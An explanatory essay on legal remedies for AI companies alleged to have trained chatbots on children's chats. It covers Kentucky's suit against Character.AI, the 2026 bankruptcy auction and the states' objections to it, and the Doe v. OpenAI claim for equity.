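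A ban on further use could apply to the data, the model or a particular activity. In 2024, after Ireland's data protection authority took it to court, X agreed never to train its chatbot Grok on public posts by European users that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. In the girl's case, a similar ban would keep her chats out of the company's next model but leave the current one unchanged. Rite Aid's five-year ban went further because it covered the whole activity. A regulator could similarly forbid a company to train on any user's chats until it had a reliable way to exclude children. That might deter a chatbot company more than losing one old model, because the company would need new conversations for every later version.

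## The 2026 disputes over Character.AI and ChatGPT

Two American court cases in 2026 involved requests for other remedies. When the company behind Character.AI went bankrupt, state attorneys general asked the judge to exclude models trained on children's chats from the sale. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs want a stake in OpenAI as compensation for the alleged use of minors' chats in training.

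### Kentucky's allegations

Character.AI lets users talk to artificial characters, many of which other users have written. On 8 January 2026 Kentucky sued the company that runs it, Character Technologies, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. It was the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

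Three of the five counts in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concern children's data, though much of the document is about sexual conversations, self-harm and misleading promises of safety. The state alleges that the company designed its characters to seem like friends, so children told them their names, ages, feelings and health problems. The company then allegedly used these conversations to train and improve its language model without parents' consent, and concealed this from users. The state calls this "unconsented 'participatory finetuning'".

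In these counts, the state does not identify a model, a dataset or a number of chats. But *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) points out that the company acknowledges in its training disclosure that it trains models on users' interactions and that the data may contain personal information. The main open questions are therefore how many of those users were children and whether anyone validly agreed on their behalf.

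Kentucky sued only under state law and expressly gave up any federal claims, including any under COPPA. Its data protection act had taken effect a week earlier, on 1 January. That act gives special protection to data from *known* children under 13, so it has the same weakness as COPPA when a child enters a false birth date. The state relies mainly on its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices to challenge the company's conduct before the act took effect.

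The state wants $2,000 for each wilful violation, an order to stop the unlawful practices, and all the profits from them. It does not ask the court to order any model deleted.

### From the bankruptcy filing to the auction

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or, as in this case, the sale of its assets.

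Two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale would have to address the company's "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". They reserved their right to object but had not yet objected, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Citing Kentucky's complaint, they said the company had more than 21.6 million US accounts. More than 2.1 million of these belonged to users who had declared that they were under 18, according to Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026).

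The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" about whether it could sell chats. It quoted a Character.AI chatbot that had promised a user it would share nothing without permission (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The Trustee asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on the sale of personal data, and appointed Lucy Thomson to the role on 18 November.

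The company divided its assets into two sales. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the intellectual property. Everything else, including the app, the models and the users' data, was open to other bidders. The states had set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the template sale contract the company filed on 5 November contained none of them.

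On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the platform. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and would take on some of the company's debts. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret because disclosure could reveal its investment strategy. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. After this came out, the Trustee and the ombudsman withdrew their objections to the choice of bidder and the judge approved it, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

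In the contract signed on 16 November, Character Technologies made promises about users' consent, age checks and minors, but these promises end when the sale closes. The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period after the sale (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The contract also required a court order that let the chats be transferred without further consent and protected the buyer from claims over past chats.

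### What the states asked for

On 20 November a coalition that had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that under these terms the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could resell the data. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address, and the company had given risk scores to users it had flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

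The states asked the court to leave children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. Jones reports that they also wanted the sale to exclude models trained on that data, and cited the FTC's orders against Everalbum and the owners of Kurbo. According to Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, also raised model deletion in a letter to the judge.

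Excluding a model from a sale is a weaker remedy than destroying it, because the bankrupt company keeps the model and could still run it or try to sell it later. The exclusion also would not affect copies that others already have. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, Character Technologies announced an agreement in 2024 to license its language model to Google. If Google received a model trained on children's chats, it would still have that model after the Delaware sale.

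Unlike a regulator, a bankruptcy judge also has to consider the creditors, who get more money if the company sells the platform while people still use it. Jones accepts this concern but argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and the models until it knows how the company built them. A short pause seems reasonable if the company has good records, because checking them would take much less time than retraining. If the records are poor, the court might not be able to determine how the company built the data and the models, even after a long pause.

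### The result of the auction

The company announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer gets the brand, website, apps and AI models. Disney gets its licence for $20 million. Immersive Holdings LLC is the backup bidder for the platform.

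In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company states that no accounts of users under 18, "or their associated data", will go to the buyer, Smirks and Pangs. It also rejects the description of the deal as "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says the buyer will continue to run the platform, and that other users' information is moving with the platform so that they can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories.

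That explanation is fair but incomplete. A companion service would be worth little to its users without their chat histories, but the states mainly complained about what the buyer could do with the data afterwards. The company says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards but doesn't describe any binding rule.

Excluding minors' accounts gives the states part of what they wanted, but including the AI models does not, unless the company can show that none of them was trained on the data the states want to exclude. As of 5 December, both sales needed the court's approval. The hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sales around 31 December.

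### Whose chats would still change hands

The exclusion depends on how the company decides who is under 18. Until late 2025 it relied on the birth date users entered, according to the Kentucky Attorney General. If the girl from the earlier example had signed up for Character.AI with a birth date that made her nineteen, her account would go to the buyer unless a later age check had identified her as a minor. Excluding the 2.1 million declared minors leaves 19.5 million of the 21.6 million US accounts. If 5% of those belonged to minors, the buyer would receive about 975,000 children's accounts, nearly half as many as the deal excludes.

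The announcement also does not explain what happens to the chats of users who have since grown up. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, and users who were 14 to 17 then are adults now. If the company goes by a user's present age, the buyer will get chats that these users wrote at 14 or 15. The states' objection avoids this problem because it covers chats that users created "when they were minors". For users who gave their real birth date, the company could apply that rule without a new age check by comparing each chat's date with the birth date on the account.

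Some of what children wrote is in other people's accounts. Users create characters by writing a description and sample dialogue, and until December 2024 minors could publish theirs for everyone to use. An adult may therefore have a long chat history with a character that a fourteen-year-old invented. The adult's history moves to the buyer, and it is unclear whether the child's description counts as her "associated data".

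The same uncertainty applies to copies in training datasets. Jones reports that the company offered its training datasets for sale or licence along with its models and users' conversations. If the company had removed the account codes from the chats in those datasets, it could exclude every minor's account and still hand over copies of minors' chats.

### Withholding the chats and removing their influence

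If the company did all this correctly and the buyer received no chats written by children, the children would benefit. The buyer's staff could not read their conversations about self-harm, advertisers could not buy those conversations, and a thief who broke into the buyer's systems would not find them there.

The models would not change. If one of them had memorised a child's message, it could still repeat it on the buyer's servers. If the chats had made the characters better at holding a teenager's attention, the buyer would get that improvement too. Jones raises this question about Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14 after using Character.AI. His mother's lawsuit ended in a settlement in October, but it is still unknown whether his chats are in the training data or helped to train the models.

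Withholding the children's chats from the sale could make it harder to remove their influence from the models later, because the buyer would have the models and the old company would have the chats. The buyer could still retrain on the remaining data, but without the chats it could not use gradient ascent or NPO, or run a membership test. The old company might soon have no staff or money, and the announcement does not mention whether it will keep the chats, delete them or give them to someone else.

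The court could solve this by giving an independent custodian the kind of sealed copy an auditor would need. The custodian could then search the training datasets and test the models without showing the chats to the buyer. The copy might also preserve evidence for families who are suing the company.

### What the filings reveal about provenance records

The company may have the records it needs to find the affected models. Jones reports that, according to the states' filings, the company assured its proposed buyer that it had records showing, for each model, the source of the training data included in the sale and the consents and policies that covered it. It qualified this assurance with the words "in material respects".

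That qualification matters because a record can be accurate about a dataset without being detailed enough to trace a particular child's data. An entry that listed "user chats, 2023" and that year's privacy policy might be correct in material respects, but it would not show whether a model had trained on a particular girl's chats.

Even the less detailed kind of record would be useful here. About a tenth of the US accounts belong to declared minors, so a model trained on a random sample of 100,000 of these accounts would have used data from about 10,000 declared minors. A company that says such a model contains no children's data should have to show how it filtered that data out. The ombudsman or the judge could ask for the records before the sale closes, which would be much easier than reconstructing them after the engineers have left.

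If the records showed that children's chats had trained a model, the court could still approve its sale, rather than order its destruction, on condition that the buyer retrained the model by a certain date. However, under the contract of 16 November, the order must not impose duties that the buyer has not accepted. A strict condition might therefore drive the buyer away, and the backup bidder might not accept it either.

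### The claim against OpenAI

The plaintiffs in *Doe v. OpenAI* sued on 13 October 2026, the day after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. American courts use the name "Doe" for people whose identity they keep private, as they often do for children. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT's terms of use are void for minors and allege that OpenAI used minors' data in training. They seek part-ownership of the company as restitution.

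Restitution makes a defendant give up what it gained at someone else's expense, while ordinary damages compensate people for what they lost. That loss is hard to measure for a girl who asked a chatbot about fractions and whose chats never leaked. With restitution, the plaintiffs do not have to calculate the dollar value of the harm to each child, but they must show that OpenAI gained something from the chats that it would be unjust to keep.

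The claim that the terms are void is ambitious, because most states treat a minor's contract as voidable. Continuing to use a service after turning 18 may confirm a voidable contract, after which the user can no longer cancel it. A void contract can't be confirmed, so if the plaintiffs are right, a 20-year-old who still uses ChatGPT could claim for the chats she wrote at 15.

OpenAI could respond that its terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, so at least some of these minors had an adult's agreement. It could also argue that the minors received a useful service in return, often for free, and that a court should subtract the value of that service from any award. Those arguments would be weaker if the user was under 13, though having given a false birth date could count against her.

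Even if the terms are void, the plaintiffs need evidence that OpenAI trained on the chats in question, and most users could not prove this without access to OpenAI's provenance records.

### How large a stake would be fair

If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and a court awarded minors a 1% stake, they would get $10 billion, or $100 for each of the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT every week. With a 0.01% stake, each would get $1. The valuation and percentages are invented, and an American case would probably cover far fewer people.

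Nobody has a reliable way to calculate that percentage. Attribution methods estimate how a training example affected a model's answers, not how it affected the company's revenue. The value of ChatGPT also comes from its engineers, chips, brand and other data. A court could count the minors' share of the training tokens, but this would undervalue any chats that OpenAI used in post-training.

Another measure is what OpenAI would have had to pay for similar conversations with valid consent. The Character.AI sale offers a very rough comparison. The buyer's $24.7 million in cash is about $1.27 for each of the 19.5 million US accounts not registered to minors, and it also covers the brand, the apps and the models. A healthy company would probably have sold for more, and the most intimate chats may be worth more than average. Still, a market price would probably give each child a few dollars rather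 than a meaningful share of OpenAI.

The plaintiffs' best argument for equity is that a fixed payment could be too low if the chats keep producing value for years, whereas a stake would grow with the company. A judge might still prefer money, because it is simpler to divide and does not make millions of children part-owners of a company they are suing. American courts can give a claimant rights in an asset that the defendant acquired with the claimant's property, but the claimant normally has to trace the property into that asset. Tracing a girl's chats into a dataset is difficult, and tracing them into OpenAI's shares would be much harder.

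### What each remedy would do for the child

The table compares the terms of the announced sale with the remedies the states and the plaintiffs want. It assumes that the court grants each remedy in full and adds nothing else.

| Remedy | Her stored chats | Models trained on them | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale | Stay with the old company | Go to the buyer unchanged | Privacy from the buyer, if the company knows her age |
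| Leaving the trained models out as well | Stay with the old company | Also stay there unchanged | The buyer does not benefit from her chats |
| Surrender of profits to Kentucky | No change | No change | Nothing directly, unless the court gives her a share |
| Equity in OpenAI | No change | OpenAI keeps using them | A share of the company's value |

Kentucky's remedy also depends on whether there is money to collect. The state would probably have to compete with other creditors for the proceeds from the sales, unless it also wins its case against the founders.

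Excluding the models does more than equity for the girl whose epilepsy is in the training data. It keeps the new owner from running a chatbot that might reveal her illness, though only deletion or retraining would deal with the old company's copy. Equity would pay her but leave the chatbot unchanged. It could also give her a financial reason to want the model to stay in use, since removing children's chats from it might lower the value of her shares.

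A girl whose chats left no private information in the model, however, would notice nothing if a company excluded or retrained the model, while a payment would at least return some of what the company gained from her. A court that found unlawful training on a large scale could reasonably order both remedies, setting a deadline for retraining without the minors' chats and requiring a payment for the period when the company used them. Money would be better than equity for this purpose because its value would not depend on keeping the old model in use.
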